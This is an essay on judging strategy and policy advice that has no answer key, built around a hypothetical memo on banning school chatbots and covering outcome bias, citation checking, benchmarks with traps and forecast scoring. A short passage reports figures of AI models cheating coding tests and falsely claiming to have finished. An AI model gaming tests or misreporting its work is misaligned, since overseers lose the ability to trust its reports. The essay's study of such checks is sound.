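# Verifying the quality of strategy and policy work when there is no ground truth

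## What it means for work to have no answer to check against

Strategy and policy work is advice about what an organisation or a government should do, usually given in a document such as a strategy paper, an options analysis or a memo with a recommendation. Someone has to decide whether the document is good enough to act on. For many other kinds of work, the judge can base that decision on *ground truth*, which is an answer or result that is established independently of the judge and that anyone can use to check the work. An answer key is ground truth for an arithmetic test, and tomorrow's weather is ground truth for tonight's forecast. Strategy and policy advice seldom has a ground truth. Psychologists and educational researchers have studied parts of this problem for decades. AI researchers have done so more recently, because they need to judge language models' output on tasks that have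 no answer key.

### A proof and a memo

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves focus. Roughly, a wave can focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is far milder than at its peak. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the models produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof checker Lean followed the next day.

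Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can verify. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step must follow from the axioms, from earlier steps, or from a theorem already in a library such as mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 of them. If a step fails, the proof does not compile. Anyone with the file and a large enough computer can rerun the check and get the same result. This is *automated feedback*, a check that a machine runs immediately and repeatably. Software tests are the other familiar example.

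With such feedback, a person or machine can try a step, see it fail, repair it and try again thousands of times without asking an expert. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026, according to Hales, Anthropic's AI system generated 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

In a hypothetical case, the superintendent of a school district with 20,000 students asks an adviser whether to ban student use of generative AI, such as chatbots. The adviser returns an eight-page memo recommending a ban through grade 8, supervised use in high school, and a review after two years. The adviser supports these recommendations with several studies of learning, a cost estimate for filtering software, an account of what neighbouring districts have done, and a judgment that younger students lose more by skipping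 practice than they gain from the tool. The school board votes next month.

No program can return a verdict on this memo, so the superintendent asks four experienced principals to mark it out of ten. They give it 8, 8, 7 and 8. These marks look *reliable*, because independent judgments of the same work agree. They may not be *valid*, though, which would require them to measure the quality the superintendent cares about. All four principals may have responded to a confident tone and a clean layout. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *JudgmentBench*, a study of how lawyers assess legal work, that raters can reach high agreement by converging on surface cues that are only loosely connected with quality.

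With ground truth, one could test the validity of a method of judging directly, by checking whether the right answers received high marks. Without it, the test is circular, because each method is in effect its own definition of quality, as Yang and colleagues point out, and so cannot also be a neutral standard for comparing itself with other methods.

### Why waiting for the result does not settle it

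Waiting to see the results is a poor way to check most strategy and policy advice, as the memo shows. In its case, waiting would mean having the board adopt the ban and seeing how it went three years later.

The district either bans the software or does not, so nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice. A two-point fall in reading scores after the ban counts against the memo only if scores would have fallen by less without the ban. A neighbouring district that allowed the software offers some comparison, but it has different families and teachers, and it had its own reasons for allowing the software. The board could get a better comparison by choosing at random which schools start the ban first. Such trials are the best remedy where they are possible, but they are hard to arrange when students have the same chatbot on their phones at home, and impossible for a choice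 that an organisation makes once and as a whole, such as a merger.

Results also come late. If the ban protects the writing of eleven-year-olds, the clearest evidence will come when they finish school, six or seven years later. By then the software will have changed, the superintendent may have left, and the board will have moved on to other issues. In some fields, waiting for results is itself dangerous. In research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, nobody can safely find out whether an advanced system is trustworthy by deploying it where it could do serious harm and watching what happens (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*).

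Outcomes also depend on chance and other things the adviser does not control. A new state test, a flu season or a change of curriculum can each move scores by more than the ban does. In law, every contested case ends in a result, but Yang and colleagues reject case outcomes as a measure of how good a legal brief is. A strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one can win because the law plainly favours its side. An assessor who always picked the winning brief might therefore be responding to the strength of the case rather than the drafting.

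More cases would help average out the luck, but cases are few and unlike one another. The district will decide this question once or twice in a decade, and the adviser's other memos dealt with bus routes, mobile phones and a school closure. To pool them into a track record, someone has to judge that they are comparable, and there is no known answer to check that judgment against either.

Finally, acting on advice changes what happens, so the result is no longer an independent test of the advice. The memo warns that a ban will push students towards unsupervised use at home. In response, the board pays for workshops for parents, and home use stays flat. The warning now looks mistaken, though it may have been the most useful paragraph in the document. A prediction can also help bring about the result it describes. An adviser predicts that supervised use will fail, so the district gives the pilot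 to its least interested schools, and its failure makes the prediction look correct.

### How much one result is worth

Even if all of those obstacles but chance disappeared, a single result would carry little information. Suppose that a good adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time and a poor adviser's 50%. The board does not know which kind it has hired and starts from even odds. One recommendation succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the adviser is the good one becomes

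0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

A failure would have lowered the probability that the adviser is good to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. A longer record helps less than one might expect. A good adviser averages six successes in ten, but that record also leaves the probability at about 55%, because the four failures offset most of the effect of the six successes. A poor adviser will get at least six out of ten right 38% of the time.

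A standard statistical test needs about 190 decisions to distinguish an adviser who succeeds 60% of the time from a known rate of 50%, given a two-sided significance threshold of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one major recommendation a month, that is sixteen years of work. To detect the same difference between two advisers whose rates are both unknown, the board needs nearly 390 decisions from each. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the decisions are independent, that the success rates hold steady, and that everyone agrees on what counted as success.

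The conclusion depends on the gap in skill between the advisers. It takes only about a dozen decisions to tell an adviser who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time, so an employer can use outcomes to spot gross incompetence fairly quickly. Outcomes are a poor guide to choosing between competent advisers, which is the choice a careful employer more often faces.

### Outcome bias

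People nonetheless give outcomes a lot of weight. The standard evidence is Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five experiments with undergraduates. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the patient dies. The physician has the same information in both versions.

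Participants rated such decisions on a seven-point scale, from +3 for clearly correct to −3 for inexcusably wrong. Across the experiments, which also covered gambles for money, a good outcome raised participants' opinion of the decision maker's thinking or competence, or made them more willing to let that person decide for them. Most of the participants whom Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes should not count in these ratings, but they let outcomes count anyway. In the gambles, participants also thought more highly of a choice when the rejected option turned out badly.

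A bad result can be real evidence of carelessness that nobody saw at the time, so judging work by its result is not always a bias. Baron and Hershey ruled out that explanation by giving participants all the relevant information that the decision maker had. Their participants were students reading short vignettes, so the study doesn't show how large the effect would be in a school board with a year to think. But the direction of the effect is worrying, because a board that sees scores fall will tend to conclude that the memo's reasoning was poor, when the arithmetic above shows that the fall should hardly change its mind. A simple protection is to write down an assessment of the memo before any results come in.

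### Where experience teaches and where it misleads

Even if we can learn little from a single outcome, a long career of them may produce good judgment. Whether the superintendent can trust a veteran depends on the kind of feedback the veteran has had. The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), distinguished *kind* learning environments, where feedback is prompt, plentiful and accurate, from *wicked* ones, where it is missing, late or misleading. A tennis player learns in a kind environment because every shot lands in or out within a second or two.

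Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked learning environment is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues to make the diagnosis, moving from bed to bed without washing hands, and so spread the disease. Patient after patient developed typhoid as predicted, and each case seemed to confirm the method. Experience in such a setting is worse than useless because it builds confidence in a harmful method.

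In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, although Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is no substitute for either condition, because people feel just as sure when neither holds.

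The adviser's view of how a ban would affect children's learning fails the second condition and perhaps the first. But the same adviser may have watched two hundred school board votes and learned within hours how each one went, so a hunch that the board will reject a total ban deserves some trust. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals are often expert in some parts of their job and not in others, and that they do not reliably know which parts are which.

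Repeated testing can also correct a field's errors, even when its individual members judge poorly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence, until experiment and then relativity forced them to drop it. They say this process works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields like psychology. School policy is more like psychology in this respect. Research across many districts may eventually show whether bans tend to help, without ever showing whether this memo was right about this district.

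### Checkability comes in degrees

So far the proof has been the example of work that a machine can check and the memo the example of work that it cannot, but both descriptions need qualifying.

A Lean check establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the one people care about. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting a, b and c to zero makes the statement false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it would compile. A competent reader would spot this error at a glance, but other statements are much harder to check. The formal statement of the classification of finite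 simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November 2026 Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

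A formal proof can similarly differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written argument into Lean can change its meaning while producing code that compiles. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof it accompanied. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but the compiled code gives no assurance about the written argument that human readers will study.

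A program can also pass a software test without doing the job, because the test covers only the cases its author thought of. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

Whether a task has a checkable answer is better treated as a matter of degree. Bowkis and colleagues, following the AI researcher Jan Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. Crisp tasks have clear success criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on, while fuzzy tasks lack such criteria and competent experts may disagree. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks cause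 trouble when human judgment is systematically flawed, because looking longer doesn't bring the judge closer to the truth. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make such flaws even harder to catch.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts work into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" domains, evaluators ask whether a precise measure improved. In "normal science", they ask whether the hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is correct. In "conceptual research", they can't rely mainly on experiments or formal proofs, and have to think the matter through. Carlsmith puts philosophy, futurism and some political debate in this last group, and thinks people have been much less successful at reaching agreement there than in science.

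Most strategy work looks conceptual on this scheme, but a single document rarely belongs to one domain throughout. A clerk can check the memo's cost estimate for filtering software against the vendor's quotation and catch a tenfold error the same day. The memo's claim that chatbots weaken practice in younger students is ordinary science, and a reader can look up whether the cited studies found that and how well they were designed. If the memo forecast how many teachers would enforce the ban by spring, the board could check that partial outcome within months. The judgment that lost practice matters more than early familiarity with the tool is conceptual, and two well-informed board members could read every source and still disagree about it.

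## Checking the facts, figures and sources first

It makes sense to start with the memo's facts, figures and sources, because these can be shown to be right or wrong. Checking them takes fairly little effort, and two careful people should usually get the same result. One serious error may also be reason enough to return the memo before anyone spends time assessing its judgments.

### Sorting the claims

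The checker first has to sort the memo's claims by kind. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) reports that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, originally defined a claim as a checkable assertion about the world. This proved too vague, so its fact-checkers replaced the definition with seven categories: quantities, correlations and causes, laws and rules, predictions, personal experience, other claims, and sentences that make no claim.

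Policy advice needs a few more categories, because it also contains citations, calculations, value judgments and recommendations. The table sorts ten sentences from the memo.

| Sentence in the memo | Kind of claim | Check that fits | Can the check settle it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More than half of students already use AI for school." | Fact | Open the survey and see whom it asked | Yes |
| "State law lets the district block chatbots on school devices." | Law or rule | Read the statute or ask the district's lawyer | Usually |
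| "The head of the teachers' union called the present policy 'unworkable'." | Quotation | Find the minutes or recording and read the words in context | Yes |
| "A recent review found 52 causal studies of AI in American schools." | Citation | Open the review and find the passage | Yes |
| "Filtering will cost $4 per student, or $80,000 a year." | Calculation | Redo the sum, then compare its inputs with the vendor's quotation and the enrolment figures | Yes |
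| "Practising with a chatbot lowers students' test scores." | Causal claim | Examine the design of the studies, and which students and tools they covered | Partly |
| "By spring, 80% of teachers will be enforcing the ban." | Forecast | Record it with a date and a way to measure it | No, but in spring |
| "A ban will increase unsupervised use at home." | Forecast that depends on the decision | Look at districts that adopted a ban | Partly |
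| "For younger students, lost practice matters more than early familiarity with AI." | Value judgment | None, though the factual assumptions behind it may be checkable | No |
| "The district should ban student use through grade 8." | Recommendation | None of its own; ask whether it follows from the rest | No |

Even the easy rows need careful checking. The claim about student use probably comes from a nationally representative 2025 survey by RAND, a research organisation. Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* reports that 54% of middle and high school students in that survey said they used AI for school. The figure leaves out elementary students, whom the ban would also cover. The sentence about the review gives the right number of papers but describes them incorrectly. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 causal papers, but only five of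 those on tools for students come from American schools.

Checking a citation takes more than confirming that its link works. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), which tests AI systems on consulting tasks, has reviewers open each source that a test item depends on and check whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim rather than a related one, and whether the task allowed its use. One AI system's answer about delivery riders in India cited a Chinese electronics datasheet and two programming questions from Stack Overflow, and all of the links led to real pages.

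Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main effort in verifying an AI-written report is tracing which passage supports which sentence. An adviser who gives page numbers saves the reviewer much of that effort.

An accurately cited source may still be unreliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. If the memo quoted one of these studies correctly, it would pass a citation check and still mislead the board.

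For causal claims, a checker must also consider whether the result applies to this district. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tutors. One found tentative evidence that a little AI-powered maths practice might help struggling middle schoolers, while in the other an AI assistant lowered college students' grades. A checker can confirm what each study found, but needs judgment to decide which one more closely resembles sixth-graders using the district's software.

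### How well experts check claims

Even specialists often misjudge claims that have a right answer. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each student had published a peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the relevant area, had proposed the research questions, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The students knew about the tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

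The hidden set contained 143 claims, 120 of which the researchers had made false by altering real sentences. In one, they swapped the names of two papers, so each got credit for the other's finding. In another, they changed a rate of about one bacterial cell in 1,000 to one in 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors associated with language learners' listening scores to the primary factor.

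Only 23 of the 143 claims were true, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts scored 60.8% because they were too trusting. They got 56 claims wrong, so even if they rejected all 23 true claims, they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. Given this mix of claims, their score doesn't mean that they did slightly better than a coin toss, and it may not be their accuracy on an ordinary report.

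Huang and colleagues give several reasons why checking a report's claims is hard. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult one can take hours to check because the evidence lies in several papers. Expertise is also narrow. In a pilot, a specialist in one branch of language-model research was slower and less accurate on a neighbouring branch. Checkers also became less attentive as the sessions went on. A second checker often helped little, because one working slightly outside their field tended to defer to the first checker.

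The researchers then had an AI agent, a system that searches and reads sources over many steps, check the same claims. When the agent disagreed with an expert, it gave its verdict and reasons, and the expert decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. The experts' accuracy was 80.4% after the first such audit, about 86% after a second with a stronger agent, and 90.9% after a third with a still stronger one. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the same study, attributes the improvement to experts comparing two concrete cases instead of starting from a blank page.

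The experts did not simply copy the agent. After reading the first agent's arguments, they were right on 80% of the hidden claims, while the published breakdown of their decisions implies that the agent itself was right on about 73%. It wrongly persuaded them to abandon a correct answer on only about 3% of the claims. But part of the experts' gain may come from seeing the same claims repeatedly, since Huang and colleagues report no comparison group that looked again without an agent's help.

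The superintendent can use this method without AI. One person writes the best case against each important claim in the memo, citing sources, and another compares that case with the adviser's evidence.

### Yes-or-no tests with built-in traps

Checking is much easier if the person who sets a task already knows some of the answers. Asthana and colleagues used this approach to build a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, from 70 management consulting assignments written by experts, each with two to four files such as spreadsheets and policy documents. Three AI research agents attempted all of them: OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deep-research and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with web search.

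Each assignment had about 15 *verifiers*, which are pass-or-fail questions about the response, such as whether a total is correct, whether a figure comes from the required source, or whether the final decision matches the expected one. Former consultants marked the responses, and a second expert reviewed every set of marks. Because the second expert saw the first one's marks, the study doesn't show how often two experts marking independently would agree.

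Many of the assignments also contain traps. Some are ordinary mistakes of the kind found in company files, such as tables in different units or a footnote that contradicts the main text. Others lead anyone who uses the first plausible number to a wrong answer. In a call-centre assignment, the headline target for call length is 5.5 minutes, but a footnote in the appendix corrects it to 6.2, which reduces how far the centre appears to miss its target from 1.3 minutes to 0.6.

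On average, o3 passed 60.2% of the verifiers, Gemini 58.2% and Claude 48.6%. Gemini passed every verifier on 14.3% of the assignments, the highest share of the three. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are a poor guide to current AI. The design would work equally well for testing a human adviser. A superintendent who knows the district's enrolment and the terms of its software contract can check whether the memo states them correctly.

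As with any software test, a high pass rate is evidence only about what the verifiers check. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) audited 25 public tasks from a software benchmark and found that in 13 of them, a program could alter the source data and still pass every test. One task was to upload a list of users. The tests checked that the program ran and that the uploaded file was in the right place and not empty, but they didn't compare the file with the original list. A program that uploaded only the first row and another that scrambled every email address both passed these tests, but one extra test caught them.

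Hua and colleagues recommend listing what the finished work must contain and what each test checks, then comparing the two lists. The superintendent asked for advice on whether to ban AI and needs the memo to cover enforcement, cost and exceptions for students with disabilities. A checker who has verified only the numbers and citations hasn't checked most of that list.

### Choosing which claims to check

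Few organisations can check everything, so the checker has to choose which claims matter most. Full Fact kept importance out of its definition of a claim because importance is subjective and changes with the news. Importance is easier to judge in a memo, where the checker can ask whether the recommendation would change if a given sentence were false. If state law forbids the filter, the board has no ban to vote on, but the board would probably vote the same way if the filter cost $95,000 instead of $80,000. The union leader's remark could be cut without affecting the argument.

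Huang and colleagues used a five-point version of this test. It ranks "backbone" claims highest, meaning those without which the main conclusion fails, followed by the evidence that directly supports them. Their example allocation gives these two groups 75% of the checks. They also prioritised claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

For numerical claims, a break-even calculation can show how much accuracy the decision needs. One of the consulting assignments compares two ways to ship 4,500 containers from Shenzhen to Rotterdam. A fixed contract costs $2,200 per container, or $9.9 million. The alternative, the spot market, costs $1,100 per container plus 1.8 tons of fuel. The client's policy file lists an old fuel price of $400 a ton but requires the adviser to look up the current one, which Asthana and colleagues put at about $620. The total spot cost is

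4,500 × ($1,100 + 1.8 × $400) = $8.19 million with the old price, and

4,500 × ($1,100 + 1.8 × $620) = $9.97 million with the current one.

The old price therefore favours the spot market, and the current price favours the fixed contract. The two options cost the same when fuel costs ($2,200 − $1,100) / 1.8, or about $611 a ton. Asthana and colleagues expected prices between $600 and $650 in mid-2026, so even the benchmark's official answer would be wrong at the bottom of that range. An adviser who knew the break-even point would check the fuel price again on the day of signing.

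Claims that the conclusion depends on need a high standard of proof because the risk of error compounds across them. If a recommendation depends on five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Checking a few of the remaining sentences at random is also useful, because careless errors in small things may point to carelessness elsewhere. But a small sample can't show that a long report is accurate. If 20 random sentences contain no errors, the error rate in the whole report could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The checker should keep this sample separate from the important and suspicious claims, which are likely to contain more errors.

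### When a claim fails

The memo's case for the ban rests mainly on the claim that practising with a chatbot lowers students' test scores. Suppose the checker opens the trial the adviser cites and finds that it compared three groups of high school students. One group practised without AI, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one with a tutoring program that gave hints but withheld answers. On a later test without AI, the chatbot group scored lower than the group that had practised without AI. The tutoring group did about as well as the group without AI, but the adviser left that result out.

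The sentence is too broad, so the recommendation has to change too. The trial supports blocking ordinary chatbots but gives no reason to block a tutor that withholds answers. The revised memo might therefore recommend a block on open chatbots through grade 8 and a supervised trial of approved tutors. The plan for high schools also needs review, because it would allow supervised use of ordinary chatbots, and the students in the trial were of high school age. If the error had instead been in the number of neighbouring districts with a ban, the adviser could correct it without changing the recommendation.

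A causal claim can also fail because newer studies have changed the evidence. The economist David Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, recalls finding only a few high-quality studies in January 2026, which showed clearly that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November, Deming had read more than 75 studies and found some cause for optimism. An adviser who reused a January literature search would cite real studies accurately but give the board an outdated picture.

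### Accurate sentences and a wrong recommendation

A recommendation can still be wrong after every error is corrected. In the consulting benchmark, 59 of 210 responses passed at least 80% of their verifiers, but only 29 of those were good enough to accept when experts' scores for overall quality also counted. Some of the other 30 may have been rejected because of the few verifiers they missed, so the experts' judgment of overall quality may not explain the whole gap.

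In the shipping decision, with fuel at $620 a ton, the fixed contract is cheaper by $72,000, which is less than 1% of the cost. Even if every figure is right, the client may do better on the spot market if it expects fuel prices to fall or might not fill all 4,500 containers. Likewise, a school board with different priorities from the adviser's could accept every corrected fact in the memo and still reject the ban. The memo could also be accurate but leave out the best option.

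## Testing judgment through forecasts and consistency

Once the memo's facts are correct, the superintendent still has to decide how far to trust the adviser's judgment about what a ban would do. Nobody can score that judgment as a whole, but it depends on smaller expectations, some of which will prove right or wrong within months. If the adviser writes those down as dated probabilities before the board votes, the superintendent can score them later. Others will never have an outcome to check them against. For those, the superintendent can ask independent forecasters to predict one another's answers, or check whether the adviser's probabilities are consistent with one another.

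### Turning an argument into dated forecasts

The forecast "By spring, 80% of teachers will be enforcing the ban" has no exact date, no measure of enforcement and no probability. A better version is "In the April staff survey, at least 80% of teachers will report enforcing the ban", with a probability attached. The superintendent should choose some of the questions, because an adviser who chooses them all can pick easy ones.

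Suppose the adviser makes five such forecasts. The second, third and fourth count only if the board adopts the ban, which it does.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board adopts the ban next month | 0.6 | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| At least 80% of teachers report enforcing it in April | 0.5 | No | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Filtering costs $100,000 or less in the first year | 0.9 | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
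| Unsupervised use at home rises by 10 points or more by April | 0.7 | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| A neighbouring district drops its own ban by June | 0.2 | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average of the last column is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For N forecasts it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²,

where f is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The adviser scores 0.95 / 5 = 0.19.

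More than half of that total comes from the forecast about home use. If the board's workshops for parents kept home use flat, the adviser lost points for a warning that worked. Making the forecast conditional by adding "if the district takes no steps to prevent it" would have avoided this, because it would have lapsed when the workshops began.

A score of 0.19 from five forecasts is weak evidence about the adviser's skill. Someone whose probabilities were exactly right would also average 0.19 on these questions, and if the events were independent, luck alone would often move their score anywhere between about 0.11 and 0.27. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, estimates in *The forecasting proficiency test* that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. At five forecasts per memo, the adviser would need twenty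 memos. Judging the adviser by whether whole recommendations succeed would take much longer, because each memo yields only one recommendation.

### Why the score rewards honesty

If the adviser believes an event has probability p but reports f, the score to expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The adviser can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. Advisers therefore get the lowest expected score by reporting their real belief, and a rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. An adviser who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by reporting 50%, and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

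Many rules that look reasonable lack this property. Suppose the superintendent penalized the adviser by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. If the adviser believed the chance was 70%, the average penalty would be 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the adviser would learn to exaggerate.

Even a proper scoring rule works only if the adviser cares about the score. An adviser who badly wants the ban could put the chance of enforcement at 90%, win the vote and accept a poor score in April. If only the most accurate adviser wins a prize, one who has fallen behind can gain by gambling on extreme probabilities.

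### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Government intelligence analysts write a kind of strategic advice, and one unit kept the probabilities needed to score its forecasts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied reports written from March 2005 to December 2011 by 15 Canadian analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. The internal drafts gave a probability for each forecast, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, but the finished reports left these numbers out. Two experts from outside the unit later determined whether the forecast events had happened.

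Across 1,514 forecasts the Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

The first number is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall. The second is the improvement from telling likely events apart from unlikely ones. The third is a penalty for poor *calibration*, as when events given a 75% probability do not happen 75% of the time. The analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182 / 0.240), compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

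The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes moved the probabilities further from 50%, for instance from 75% to 90%, the typical gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They tested this correction on the same forecasts they used to derive it, and they warn other organisations to study their own records before copying it. An overconfident adviser's probabilities would need to move closer to 50%.

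The analysts did well even on the forecasts that experts had rated as harder, so their good scores don't seem to come only from easy questions, such as whether a war will start in the next six months, when wars seldom do. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 more forecasts and was able to score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. It again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the result.

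Mandel and Barnes scored 39% of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. They left out the quarter that explained events rather than predicting them, the 15% that were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"), and forecasts that had no number or were too vague to check. Counting the vague forecasts as partly right or wrong raised the Brier score only to 0.090. But the memo's most important claims, about the effects of a ban, are conditional or explanatory, and the study gives no evidence about how well experts make those.

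### How accurate cost estimates have been

Regulators' cost estimates are more like the memo, because they predict what a policy will do. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared predictions for 28 rules with later assessments. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

Regulators were better at predicting unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of a pollutant. The two main federal agencies in the study, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, often estimated unit costs accurately, and their errors went in both directions. Their estimates of total costs were too high mainly because they misjudged how much a rule would change. Some firms were already cleaner than the agency thought, and others did not comply.

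The same thing could happen with the memo's $80,000 estimate for filtering software. If the district installs the filter for only 14,000 of its 20,000 students, it will pay $56,000. The estimate would be too high even though the price per student was right, and the ban would protect fewer students than promised in the memo. Harrington and colleagues suggest that regulators who overestimate a rule's costs in this way may have overestimated its benefits too.

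Their sample was not random. In an earlier version of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson explain that a rule qualified only if someone had written a fairly detailed study of its actual costs. Several experts they consulted recommended rules whose costs the experts believed regulators had misjudged, but Harrington and colleagues found no such study for some of these rules. They counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 25% of the later figure.

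A later project that used roughly the same standard found a similar pattern. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports ten overestimates of cost, two underestimates and no accurate predictions. Estimates of benefits were too high in ten cases, too low in six and accurate in six. The cost result is weaker than it looks because nine of the ten overestimates come from two programmes, one setting efficiency standards for five household appliances and the other lending money for water treatment in four states. Morgenstern cautions against drawing statistical conclusions from so few and such varied cases.

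A reader also cannot simply distrust every official cost estimate. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of rail projects in eight American cities, where local officials grossly underestimated costs and overestimated passenger numbers. Federal subsidies favoured expensive projects, so the officials had a reason to be optimistic. A school district would do better to keep separate records for software, staffing and building work, and to note who stood to gain from each estimate.

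*A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) covers 28 studies of American environmental rules and found that the most common sources of error were wrong assumptions about conditions before the rule and too little allowance for new technology. Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the data collection when the rule is adopted. Here, that means surveying students about home use before the ban starts, since nobody can reconstruct that figure afterwards.

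### Forecasting what nobody will observe

The board also wants to know how much better eighth-graders would write in 2032 with the ban than without it. The district will see only one of those futures, so no Brier score is possible. *Reciprocal scoring*, a method proposed by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, gives forecasters a different target, which is one another's forecasts. For the ban, it would work like this:

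1. The district recruits people with good records on forecasts that did resolve, and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate.
2. Each person predicts the average writing score in 2032 under present policy.
3. Each person predicts the same score on the assumption that the ban starts immediately and everything else stays the same.
4. The district pays each person more the closer their predictions come to the median prediction of the other group.
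5. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the ban.

The word "immediately" matters because forecasters who hear only "if the district bans chatbots" may reason that districts adopt bans when scores are already falling, and so predict low scores even if they think bans help. Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates, which governments are most likely to impose when an epidemic is at its worst.

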